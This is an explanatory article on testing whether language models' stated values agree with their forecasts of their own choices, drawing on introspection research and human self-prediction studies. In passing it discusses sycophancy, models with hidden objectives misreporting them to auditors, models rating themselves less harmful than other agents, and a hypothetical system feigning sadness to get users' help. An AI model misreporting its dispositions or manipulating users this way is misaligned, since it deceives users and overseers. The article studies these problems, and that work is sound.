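# Testing language models' stated values against their predictions of their own choices

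## What a stated value, a self-prediction and a later choice are

Self-prediction tests compare a language model's forecast of its own behavior with what it then does. Researchers use them to judge how far to trust a model's reports about itself, including reports of what it values. A chat assistant will readily describe its priorities when a user asks, but a reader cannot tell from the wording whether the description is specific to that model or would fit almost any assistant.

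A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing to predict how a passage continues, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further to make it a usable assistant. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples, which adjusts the numerical weights that determine its output. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Developers can also fine-tune a model toward a written description of the character they want. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on tests before release, describes fine-tuning toward the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution.

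A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but its context changes from one conversation to the next. The context is all the text available to the model when it answers, including instructions, the user's messages (the prompt) and whatever the model has already written. Separate contexts share only the weights. Experimenters collect a model's forecast in one context and its behavior in another, because a model that predicted it would hold firm and was then tested in the same conversation might hold firm only to match its earlier words. Even an identical prompt can produce different answers, since the software usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so measuring a tendency requires running many trials and counting how often each answer appears.

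The same training history is a reason to be careful with fluent self-descriptions. Pretraining text is full of people reporting their wishes and feelings, and it includes papers and fiction about AI. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, argue that a model can produce "I want a glass of water" from such material without wanting anything. Human feedback can distort self-descriptions further, because raters may reward some and penalize others. For example, Perez and Long note that training a romantic chatbot to appeal to users could encourage claims of emotion. Models' descriptions of their own conduct face a similar problem. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, suggest that models learn a shared picture of how AI assistants behave, and that nothing in the usual training rewards a model for keeping track of its own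 tendencies. A model that outputs "I value honesty" may in fact value honesty, but it could well output the same sentence if it did not.

### One tendency, measured three ways

Blandfort and Pawar tested how often models abandon a correct answer when a user insists that another option is correct. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style collection covering 57 subjects, and measured the share of initially correct answers that each model abandoned. They excluded initially wrong answers because abandoning those under pressure is not a failing. Giving way in order to please the user is usually called sycophancy.

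A researcher can collect a model's stated values, its self-predictions and the measured rate of its choices. A stated value is the model's answer to a question about its priorities, such as "I put honesty above pleasing people." A self-prediction is its estimate of how often it would act in a certain way, such as "I would give way in 5 of 100 such cases." Blandfort and Pawar ask for this estimate in almost those terms ("Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you…"). The researcher finds the measured rate by running the conversations and counting how often the model gives way. Measured over a range of situations, this rate describes a disposition, or a tendency to act in a certain way.

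The stated value ranks two considerations without specifying a situation or a number, so no single conversation can refute it. The forecast specifies both. Blandfort and Pawar also use a form between the two. They describe a conflict between two values and ask in how many of 100 such situations the model would put one above the other, which lets them score a statement about priorities.

A model's stated value, its prediction of its own choice and its later choice can be inconsistent with one another. The table below uses invented figures, and the stated value in every row is that honesty matters more than pleasing people.

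| Forecast (gives way, per 100) | Measured rate (per 100) | Statement and forecast | Forecast and choice | Statement and choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | agree | agree | agree |
| 5 | 60 | agree | disagree | disagree |
| 60 | 60 | disagree | agree | disagree |
| 60 | 5 | disagree | disagree | agree |
| 5 | 20 | agree | disagree | agree, loosely |
| 40 | 90 | disagree | disagree | disagree |

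A model that forecasts 5 and gives way 60 times describes itself consistently but does not act as it describes. Its statement and forecast can agree because the same learned picture of an honest assistant can produce both. A model that forecasts 60 and gives way 60 times has predicted itself correctly, but its stated value is misleading. If a model forecasts 5 and gives way 20 times, the forecast is off by a factor of four, but the stated value is arguably still accurate, since ranking one value above another does not fix how often the model must act on the higher one.

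Comparing a stated value with a choice also requires interpretation. A model may abandon a correct answer because it takes the user's insistence, reasonably or not, as evidence that the answer was wrong. That would be poor judgment about the facts, and it wouldn't necessarily mean that the model ranks pleasing people above honesty. A researcher can compare a model's prediction with the measured rate without first settling why the model made its choices, because both concern the same countable event.

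Raw accuracy can overstate how well a model predicts its own choices. If a model gives way in 5 of 100 cases, a forecaster who always predicts "it will hold firm" is right 95 times without knowing which cases are the exceptions. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, correct for this with a dummy predictor, a rule that uses only the overall distribution of the model's behavior. It always gives the most common answer to yes-or-no questions and the average for rates. They call the improvement over this rule skill, so a skill score of zero means that the self-report added nothing about the particular case. A raw score can also be high when the forecast is far off. Zeng and colleagues grade a forecast rate as one minus the squared error, so a forecast of 5% against a measured 60% still scores about 0.70 out of 1.

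### Why anyone asks

Self-reports may be useful because researchers can measure conduct directly only in the situations they manage to stage. Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 ran about 4,100 sessions from a list of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, with one model simulating users and tools and another scoring the conduct. Anthropic nevertheless writes that "full coverage is impossible" and lists areas with limited coverage, including very long tasks, work alongside other models and conversations in languages other than English. It adds that some behaviors are too rare to characterize well in any feasible number of sessions, which it considers an inherent limit of behavioral testing. In the running example, an auditor might know how a model handles pushback on exam questions but have no measurement of how it handles pushback late in a week-long engineering project. Blandfort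 and Pawar expect developers to turn to stated values and self-forecasts in such settings.

Self-reports can also help in alignment audits, which look for hidden and unwanted objectives in a model that seems well behaved. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on training models to disclose such objectives, points out that linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, can help detect a hidden objective, while self-reports can also describe it. However, a model with a hidden objective may misreport it. For this reason, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) recommends pairing questions about a model's safety-relevant dispositions with behavioral tests, during and after fine-tuning.

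Research on the possible welfare of AI systems relies more heavily on self-reports. In *Exploring model welfare*, Anthropic names model preferences and signs of distress as topics for study and says it is deeply uncertain about many of the underlying questions. Researchers can observe some preferences in models' choices. Anthropic offers its models pairs of tasks and records which they pick, and *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compares models' verbal reports with their movements through a virtual environment where different options carry costs and rewards. It is much harder to set up a choice that would show whether a model objects to the deletion of its weights or to training that shapes what it reports about itself.

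Anthropic uses another model to interview Claude Mythos 5.1, starting from 41 questions and running around 25 interviews on each. The interviewer varies its persona and follow-up questions so that researchers can see whether the answers hold steady, and they mostly do. Yet in 93.9% of responses, Claude Mythos 5.1 noted that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic doubts that this warning reflects advanced self-awareness and suggests that it may come from training data that discusses the problem. Anthropic showed a draft of the passage giving this view to three instances of the model, and all three objected to it. More interviews cannot resolve this dispute, because the same doubt applies to every further answer.

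Some researchers think the interviews are worth holding anyway. One is Robert Long, who directs the nonprofit Eleos AI Research and co-wrote Perez and Long. According to *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle*, he would treat the answers with caution, but expects them to become more meaningful as models become more capable, and thinks that asking sets a good precedent.

### Starting from questions with known answers

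Perez and Long propose making a model's self-reports more trustworthy by fine-tuning it on questions about itself whose answers people can check, unlike questions about its desires. The training questions would cover its capabilities (can it take images as input, how accurate is it on a given topic) and its internal processes (which part of the input most influenced an answer). For many questions about internal processes, researchers would first need better tools for reading the network. One of the proposed questions, "What would your response to question Q be?", is the simplest form of self-prediction.

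Researchers would then test the model on kinds of question that the training left out. For example, they might ask a model trained to describe its uncertainty what its internal representations contain. Success would suggest that the model can correctly apply a concept it learned from text to itself in a new case. Only then would researchers ask about preferences or pain. The proposal depends on this last step, from questions that researchers can check to questions that they can't. Perez and Long hope it will work but are not confident.

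A model might also do well in training without introspecting. It could rely on text it has read about itself or similar models, or it could write out many answers on a topic and draw conclusions from them, as an observer would. Perez and Long propose removing such text from the training data where possible and restricting step-by-step reasoning before the answer. They would also train a control copy on ordinary factual questions and impersonal versions of the self-questions, such as questions about average accuracy on a mathematics exam instead of "your" accuracy. Researchers would then ask both copies whether they have desires, for example. If the copy trained to introspect answered yes 30% of the time and the control 20%, the ratio of 1.5 would estimate how much the introspective training had contributed.

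Researchers would also check for consistency by rewording the question, leading the model toward opposite answers, sampling repeatedly, and comparing near-identical models that differ only in details such as the order of their training examples. Contradictory answers would be evidence that the reports are unreliable, but not that the model lacks the state it reports. A parrot that says both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain" may well feel pain. Consistent answers would be only modest support for the reports, because a model repeating a well-learned script would also be consistent. Perez and Long also warn that the training could alter what it is meant to reveal. If it rewards a model both for truthfulness and for reporting a certain preference, the model could satisfy both demands by acquiring the preference.

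### A model's forecast against an outsider's

An accurate self-report doesn't show where the model got the information. Zeng and colleagues count a report as successful whenever it matches observed behavior, whether the model drew on something internal, cues in the prompt or general knowledge of language models. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ask more narrowly whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. In their example, Alice sits in class thinking about her unwell grandmother. She knows what she is thinking about, and her classmates have no comparable way to find out.

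Binder and colleagues define introspection by two conditions. A model M1 knows a fact by introspection if M1 reports the fact correctly when asked, and if a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. The second condition excludes the fact that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6, because many models can work it out. It also excludes "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" if M1's training included many corrections of its multiplication, since M2 could draw the same conclusion from them. Without such corrections, the statement might qualify.

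In practice, Binder and colleagues fine-tune M2 on examples of M1's behavior, in the same number and mix that M1 itself receives, and assume that this is roughly equivalent for their purpose to giving M2 all of M1's training data. Both models then make predictions about what M1 will do on new prompts. M1's are self-predictions and M2's are cross-predictions, and the self-prediction advantage is how much more accurate M1's are. One possible source of this advantage is self-simulation, in which M1 internally computes the answer it would give and then identifies the property it was asked about.

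Accuracy is how close M1's prediction is to its own behavior, and advantage is how much closer it is than M2's prediction. If M1 gives way to insistent users in 8 of 100 cases, and both M1 and M2 predict 7 from the same record, M1's self-prediction is accurate but there is no sign of privileged access. If M1 gives way in 60 cases and predicts 40, while M2 predicts 10, M1's self-prediction is poor but it still has an advantage. Both models need the same record because M2 would otherwise do worse for lack of data, even if M1 had no privileged access.

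Blandfort and Pawar add two comparisons. A generic-agent question keeps the situation the same but asks how often capable AI agents in general would give way, instead of how often "you" would. The cross-model mean uses the average measured rate of other models as the forecast, without asking any question. Both show how accurate a forecast can be without information specific to M1, which may add little for some behaviors. If nearly every model gives way about 8 times in 100, a forecast of 8 will be close for all of them, and even a model with perfect self-knowledge could do little better than an outsider. For this reason, Binder and colleagues chose pairs of models with similar abilities that behave differently on the test questions.

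## Why better self-prediction would lend weight to a stated value

Researchers measure a self-prediction advantage on choices they can count, but stated values matter most for choices they can't, such as whether a model would cut corners late in a long project that nobody can stage. According to Binder and colleagues, a link between the two could mean that asking a model about its goals or its possible suffering reveals something new. People now presume that the answers are artifacts of the model's training data, but the training data would not entirely dictate them if the model could introspect.

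An argument from a self-prediction advantage to a stated value needs five premises:

1. A stated value implies something about the model's choices.
2. A model that knew its own values could predict those choices better than equally informed outsiders.
3. The advantage that researchers observe has no simpler cause.
4. Skill at predicting testable choices carries over to choices that nobody can test.
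5. The model reports what it knows.

A model's statement "I put honesty above pleasing people" would be more credible if the model had an advantage in predicting its own choices. Knowledge of its own values would give a model this advantage, but so might other things. The advantage is therefore evidence of that knowledge only to the extent that the other causes are unlikely.

### From a stated value to a choice

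Predicting a model's conduct can tell us whether the statement "I put honesty above pleasing people" is true only if some conduct would count against it. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance what would count against it, such as abandoning correct answers under pressure in more than 20 of 100 cases. Careful researchers could choose different thresholds, since the choice is partly a judgment call.

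The statement also has to apply outside the conversation in which the model makes it. Perez and Long mention a hypothesis that language models take on different personas in different contexts. If so, contradictory self-reports could each be true in the context where the model makes them. A model's statement in an interview might then describe the persona it has there and be little evidence about the persona that writes code for a week.

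Models' descriptions of themselves often don't match their behavior well. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' descriptions of their own traits with human ratings of their behavior. The average correlation was 0.09, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with a second, independent set of ratings, so the models did differ in ways that observers could see. The two sets of ratings agreed especially well on guardedness, or how cautious a model is (0.63), but the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings on that trait was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

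This gap between models' self-descriptions and their behavior concerns traits rather than values. It does not refute the premise that a self-description implies something about behavior, because a guarded model that calls itself unguarded is wrong only if that premise holds. The gap is a reason to start with low confidence in a model's self-description until separate evidence shows that the model knows itself.

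### Self-knowledge that yields no advantage

When nearly all models behave alike, even a model that predicts its own choices perfectly has little or no advantage over an outsider. Developers want their models to have many of the same values, such as honest reporting of test results, so a self-prediction test is likely to be weakest on the values they most want to confirm.

Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a behavior is specific to one model, and so how much self-knowledge could add to a prediction of it. They compute r, the correlation between the model's measured rates across situations and the cross-model mean, and estimate c, the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could reach given the random error in the measured rates. The model-specific share is 1 − (r/c)². If c is 0.90 and r is 0.45, the share is 0.75. If r is instead 0.88, the share is only about 0.04, because the other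 models' behavior already predicts nearly everything.

Blandfort and Pawar's estimates of this share ranged from about 0.04, for accuracy on different exam subjects, to about 0.97, for tests of whether a model working as an agent breaks the policies it is supposed to follow. The exam estimate is low because models mostly find the same subjects hard. Finding no advantage on the exam subjects is therefore almost no evidence about self-knowledge, while the same result on the policy tests is much more informative. Blandfort and Pawar treat the share as an upper limit because a model may be unable to report some of the stable traits that set it apart.

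Agreement between models can also hide information that one of them has. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers used that model's own internal activity as it processed the question, and others used a different model's. Across all the questions, the model's own activity gave little or no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so either model's activity could be used to predict the other's correctness. On questions that only one model got right, the model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. The classifiers extracted this information from outside the models, so the result doesn't establish that the models could have reported it.

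An outsider with a long record of a model's choices could also catch up. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) says that a model has strict privileged access to something only if an observer who knows just the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover it. Values fit this definition poorly, because an observer who sees enough output could work out a value that shapes many choices, much as colleagues can learn how generous someone is. This puts the first two premises in some tension, because the more a value implies about choices, the easier it is for outsiders to learn. The model is most likely to have an advantage when the outsider's record is short or the situation is new.

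A model could also know its values and still predict its choices badly. It might rank honesty first, as it says, but underestimate how convincing an insistent user will be. Its poor prediction would then come from misjudging the situation.

### Advantages that need no knowledge of values

Self-simulation is the main rival explanation for a model's advantage in predicting its own choices. Binder and colleagues give the example of asking a model for the second character of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount." The model could internally arrive at "Fuji" and read off the "u." Similarly, if asked whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options, it could compute its pick and then check whether that option is the more wealth-seeking one. Its advantage over another model would be real, because the other model cannot carry out the same computation, but it would not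 need to represent anything like "I care little about money."

A value concerns many situations at once, so stating one is closer to saying how often you do something than to predicting a single answer. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a property of a single answer is present in the forward pass that produces it, while a rate of behavior across many contexts exists only as a policy stored in the weights. A forward pass is one run of computation through the network, which produces one piece of text. If they are right, a model could be good at predicting its answer to a particular question but have nothing to draw on when asked how often it gives way.

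A researcher could infer a model's values from many of its self-simulated choices, but would need a prompt for each choice and could simply run the model on those prompts instead. Binder and colleagues acknowledge this about their own tasks.

A model's advantage in predicting itself can also come from similarity. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out that a model is always more similar to itself than to any other model. Suppose one model learned mainly from formal prose and another from chat logs. When asked which of two sentences is better English, the first may favor the formal one, and it may also be more likely to write it. Its answers would then match its own writing better than the other model's writing, even if it had no access to its internal states. The fairest comparison is with a near-identical model, such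 as one trained the same way from different random starting values. Across 21 models, Song, Mahowald and Hu found no extra match between a model's answers and its own behavior after accounting for similarity.

Comparing how well a model predicts itself and a near-identical model would be a hard test to pass if researchers applied it to values. The two models will usually have near-identical values, so a model that knew its own would predict the other almost as well as itself. To find an advantage for self-prediction, researchers would need behaviors on which the two models measurably differ.

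A model might also have read about itself, for example in a description of its intended character such as Claude's constitution. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, the outside model receives only examples of the first model's behavior, so a model that had learned such a description could predict itself more accurately than the outside model by recalling it. Binder and colleagues doubt that prior knowledge explains their results, since their models predicted themselves poorly before fine-tuning. The concern would be greater for questions about values, which such descriptions cover directly.

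### What a self-report adds to shared knowledge

A self-report can also look informative because it reflects what is true of assistants in general. Partial correlation measures how closely two things go together after removing what a third thing explains. Suppose that across many situations a model's self-reports correlate 0.50 with its behavior, the cross-model mean correlates 0.60 with its behavior, and the self-reports and the cross-model mean correlate 0.70 with each other. If x, y and z stand for these three correlations in that order, the partial correlation is:

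(x − yz) / √((1 − y²)(1 − z²))

The product yz is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, the correlation the self-reports would have with behavior if they were informative only because they resemble the cross-model mean. Subtracting it from 0.50 leaves 0.08. The denominator, √(0.64 × 0.51) or about 0.57, adjusts for how much variation remains in the behavior and the self-reports after the cross-model mean has explained its part. Dividing gives about 0.14, so self-reports that looked fairly informative at 0.50 add little for anyone who already knows how other models behave.

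Most of the difference comes from the overlap between the self-reports and the cross-model mean. If those two correlated at only 0.30 and the other two figures stayed the same, the partial correlation would be about 0.42.

In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, the average partial correlation was 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when models reported on themselves from a general description of the situation, and 0.12 when they saw the exact test questions. Even a clearly positive figure would not prove self-knowledge, because the calculation attributes to the self-report any predictive information that the cross-model mean lacks. A model might have read the questions well and noticed something that would affect any assistant.

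### How strict a definition of introspection to use

Researchers disagree about which simpler causes they must rule out before calling a self-report introspective. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a lightweight definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The model writes a sentence, judges how adventurous it looks, and correctly infers that its temperature is low. They count this as minimal introspection because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the report. They do not count a model's account of how it wrote a poem, in which it claimed to have read the poem aloud several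 times. That account most likely came from imitating human writers.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that the lightweight definition of introspection is too broad. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake, they can correctly report a fever, but they have not introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer. Under the definition Song and colleagues propose, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an uninformed outsider could by any method that uses the same amount of computation or less. They require this because a self-report is no more useful than an outside evaluator who could match it with as little computation.

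This definition is stricter than the one Binder and colleagues use, in which the model has to beat another model that has the first model's training data. Song, Lederman and colleagues require it to beat every method that takes no more computation, including running the model and looking at what it does. Taken literally, this requirement seems to exclude self-simulation of a short answer, because a third party could get the answer with about the same computation. But they cite the results of Binder and colleagues as evidence of privileged self-access, so they may not mean the requirement that strictly.

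In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection. One is privileged access, meaning the report must depend on internal states in a way the input alone cannot explain. The other is second-order computation, meaning the model must represent something about its own representations, such as "my answer was produced by guessing." They argue that privileged access is not enough because everything a language model does uses its internal states. A model that labels a film review as positive derives the label from its internal activity, which nobody calls introspection. They also describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activity in a network exceeds a threshold. The rule could be highly accurate without monitoring any state as its own.

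| Definition | What the self-report needs | Inferring temperature from one's own text | Self-simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Accuracy and a causal link to the state | Counts | Counts |
| Binder and colleagues | Success where a stronger model with the same training data fails | Does not count if the other model sees the text | Counts |
| Song, Lederman and colleagues | More reliability than any equally cheap method open to a third party | Does not count | Unclear |
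| Singh and colleagues | Privileged access and second-order computation | Does not count | Does not count |

An auditor who only wants better forecasts could accept self-simulation and ignore the second-order condition. The argument about stated values needs more than self-simulation, because "I value honesty" describes the model and is not a single simulated answer. But it may not need everything that Singh and colleagues ask for. They criticize the claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own states, and they note that some philosophers think people know themselves by the same kind of inference they use on others. If a model inferred its values accurately, it would still be useful to ask the model about them.

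A more useful requirement for stated values may be grounding, which means that a different internal state would have led to a different self-report. It is one of four criteria for self-reports in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). The other three are that the report is accurate, that the state influences the report internally, without the model inferring it from its own earlier output, and that the model registered the fact about its state before putting it into words. Lindsey's example of an ungrounded report is a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because training taught it that phrase. "I value honesty" could also be true but ungrounded. If further training then made the model less honest, it might keep repeating the sentence. Researchers can check for grounding by changing a model's behavior and seeing whether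 its self-reports change too, which Binder and colleagues tried with single answers.

Behavior alone may not show which mechanism is at work. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that it is often hard to establish introspection from accurate self-description without evidence about the process inside the network. Singh and colleagues suggest what such evidence might look like. A signal that supposedly means "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and the model should use it, for example by hedging its answers. Researchers should also be able to separate the signal from whatever cue usually triggers it. An equivalent for values might be a signal that tracks a model's tendency to deceive across unrelated tasks and shapes what the model says about its honesty.

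### From testable choices to untestable ones

Whether a model's skill at self-prediction carries over to longer tasks and new situations depends partly on how it makes its predictions. If it simulates itself, its predictions should get worse as the behavior gets longer, because it can't simulate a week of work in one forward pass. If it has a general and accurate representation of its own tendencies, it has a better chance of predicting what it will do in new situations. Two models with the same advantage in predicting their own answers to short questions could therefore deserve different amounts of trust when they predict their behavior on a long project.

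Success at self-prediction in one domain is also weak evidence of success in another. Ashuach and colleagues looked for model-specific information about whether a model would answer correctly, and found it for factual questions but not for mathematical ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. Training models to predict themselves has so far produced mostly narrow gains.

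Carry-over could also fail without anyone noticing, if a model answered unfamiliar questions about itself by falling back on habits from earlier training. Perez and Long propose testing the model on kinds of question left out of training, which can expose this failure. The test becomes more convincing as those kinds get further from the training questions. It can't show whether carry-over extends to questions with no checkable answer, because there is nothing to check the model's answers against.

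That step is larger for some questions than for others. Some choices are untested because staging them costs too much. If the model's forecasts stayed accurate in tests on projects of one hour, four hours and a day, an auditor could extrapolate to a week with some confidence. The auditor has no such series of measurements for a question such as whether the model has unmet desires.

### Knowing and reporting

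A model may know something about itself and not report it. Perez and Long give the example of a system that tells a user it will feel sad unless they help it search for information. It has no such feelings and says this only because it helps get the task done. They think self-reports would be unusually useful for getting people to help, because people can't verify them and may react strongly to them.

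Withholding need not be strategic. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) notes that a model might suppress an introspective signal in its answers while researchers could still recover it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible words. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better. In such cases, a poor score partly reflects what the model was trained to say.

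Models also tend to predict their own behavior too favorably. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models about harmful behaviors, the models' estimates were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar could not fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting, and they advise against treating a model's "I would not" as reassurance.

A model's denial that it would cut corners can be weak evidence that it won't. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an 80% chance that a model will not cut corners on a certain project. Out of 1,000 such models, 800 will not cut corners and 200 will. If a model answers "I would not" 95% of the time when that is true and 90% of the time when it is false, 760 of the 800 and 180 of the 200 will give that answer. The answer is true for 760 of these 940 models, so it should raise the auditor's belief from 80% to only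 about 81%.

Now suppose that models which will cut corners say "I would not" only 30% of the time. Then 60 of the 200 say it, and 760 of the 820 denials are true. After a denial, the auditor's belief that the model will not cut corners should rise to about 93%. The honest models answer the same way in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how often the models that will cut corners deny it. The same change makes an admission more informative. If the model says "I would," the auditor's belief that it will not cut corners should fall to about 67% in the first case and about 22% in the second.

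Better self-prediction would lend weight to a stated value by giving an auditor reason to think that false denials are rare. The auditor could estimate their frequency by staging situations where models might cut corners and counting how often those that did had said they would not. Whether a false denial comes from ignorance, flattery or deceit makes no difference to this estimate. Applying the estimate to a project that can't be tested assumes that the model is as candid there as it was in the tests. But a model that misreports strategically has the least reason to do so where researchers can check, so the estimate could be too low for the projects where the auditor has to rely on it.

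## How well people predict their own conduct

Psychologists compared people's accounts of themselves with outsiders' guesses long before anyone tested language models this way. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that a correct account of what influenced you shows you were aware of the influence only if it is more accurate than the account of an observer who has just a general description of the situation and your response.

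In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people explaining their choices usually pick a plausible cause, such as the knit of the stockings, rather than look inward. An outsider from the same culture would pick the same cause, and both would be right whenever it happened to be the real one.

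Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counseling job. The experimenters varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and would later meet the reader. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed the effects from one-line descriptions. The experimenters could calculate how much each fact actually affected the ratings by comparing readers who saw different versions.

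| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were right about what affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers did just as well (0.98). On the other three qualities, neither group was accurate.

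Each of these correlations compares averages for only five facts, so the low ones could easily be chance. Averages also hide individual differences. If one reader marked the applicant down for the spilled coffee and another did not, both could report this correctly, but the averages would not show it. Critics who reanalyzed the data found clear evidence that readers had some access to their own reasons.

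The wider dispute was partly about which reports to trust. Ericsson and Simon (1984) argued that verbal reports are a rich source of data when researchers combine them with other evidence. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people's reports might be more accurate if an experimenter interrupted them during a decision. They had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants'.

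### Observers who reproduce a self-description

Nisbett and Wilson borrowed part of their argument from Daryl Bem, who wrote in 1967 that if participants' reports match observers' reports, there is no need to assume that participants draw on privileged knowledge. Bem's best-known demonstration reused an experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith. Their participants worked on dull tasks and then, for either $1 or $20, told the next person that the tasks were fun. Those paid $1 later rated the tasks 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, and those paid $20 rated them −0.05. The usual explanation was that lying for so little made people uncomfortable, and they relieved the discomfort by deciding that the tasks had been enjoyable.

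Bem's students only heard a description of one participant and estimated how much he had enjoyed the tasks. They guessed 0.52 for a man who received $1 and −1.96 for one who received $20. The students had not lied and had no discomfort to relieve, but their guesses reproduced the difference between the two payment groups. Their guesses were lower overall.

Matching answers don't prove that people reached them in the same way. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that observers who focused on the actor reproduced one kind of self-description, while observers who focused on the situation reproduced another. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and Self-Perception*, proposed that Bem's theory explains attitude change in people who act roughly in line with their attitudes, and that the discomfort theory explains it in people who act against them, such as those who call a dull task fun.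 If Fazio and colleagues are right, Bem's observers reached the same answers as the participants in a different way. So when outsiders' guesses match self-reports, privileged knowledge isn't needed to explain the self-reports, though people may still have it.

### Forecasts of generous acts

In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) studied how people predict future choices rather than how they explain past ones. They started from the finding that people typically think they are more generous than their peers. Since most people can't be more generous than the typical person, they must be overrating themselves or underrating others. Epley and Dunning asked people to predict both their own behavior and their peers', then compared the predictions with what people did.

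In one study, Cornell students predicted whether they would buy a flower in an upcoming charity sale. Another used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In a third, students could give part of a $5 payment to charity.

| Choice | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for peers | What people did |
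|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a flower for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in the game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Giving from a $5 payment | $2.44 | $1.83 | $1.53 |

The forecasts for peers were closer to actual behavior in all three cases. For the flower sale, students overestimated themselves by 40 percentage points and their peers by 13. In The Psychologist (2014), Dunning describes the same pattern in later studies, including some on voting, and concludes that people are better at predicting others' behavior than their own.

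One reason may be that people rely too much on their intentions. Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the Psychology of Self-Prediction*, describe similar optimism about giving blood, saving money and finishing work on time, and examine how far people consider the obstacles to carrying out their intentions. Helzer and Dunning (2012) asked Cornell undergraduates to predict exam grades and found that they gave more weight to aspirations when predicting their own grades, while peers gave more weight to past results. Outsiders may therefore predict better because they know less about a person's aspirations, or at least give them less weight.

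The outsider's question also needs careful wording. Psychologists have found that people predict more selfless behavior from one randomly chosen person than from a whole population, although the two predictions should match. A comparison between "you" and "people in general" could therefore reflect this difference between individuals and groups as well as a flattering view of oneself, a bias that language models share.

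### Getting the level wrong and the order right

People's forecasts of their own behavior can be too high on average and still help identify who will act. Suppose that, of 100 students, 83 say they will buy a flower and 43 do, and that all 43 buyers are among the 83. The forecasts are far too high overall, but all 17 students who said no were right. An outsider who gives each student a 56% chance of buying estimates the total more accurately but can't tell which students will buy.

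Epley and Dunning confirmed this distinction in a 2006 follow-up, *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction*. People's self-predictions were more biased on average than predictions by peers, but correlated more strongly with what each person did. Similarly, Armor and Sackett (2006) note that people expect to finish tasks too early, yet their estimates of how long a task will take tend to correlate quite highly with the actual times. A test would therefore have to report both the average error, to show the bias, and the correlation, to show this kind of self-knowledge.

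### What friends know

Epley and Dunning's outsiders mostly knew nothing about the person in question, but those in Vazire and Mehl's *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008) knew a great deal. Eighty undergraduates rated how often they did various everyday things compared with the average person, and up to three friends, relatives or partners rated each student in the same way. The students then wore a small recorder that captured 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes for four days. Research assistants coded what the student was doing in each of the roughly 300 usable recordings per student.

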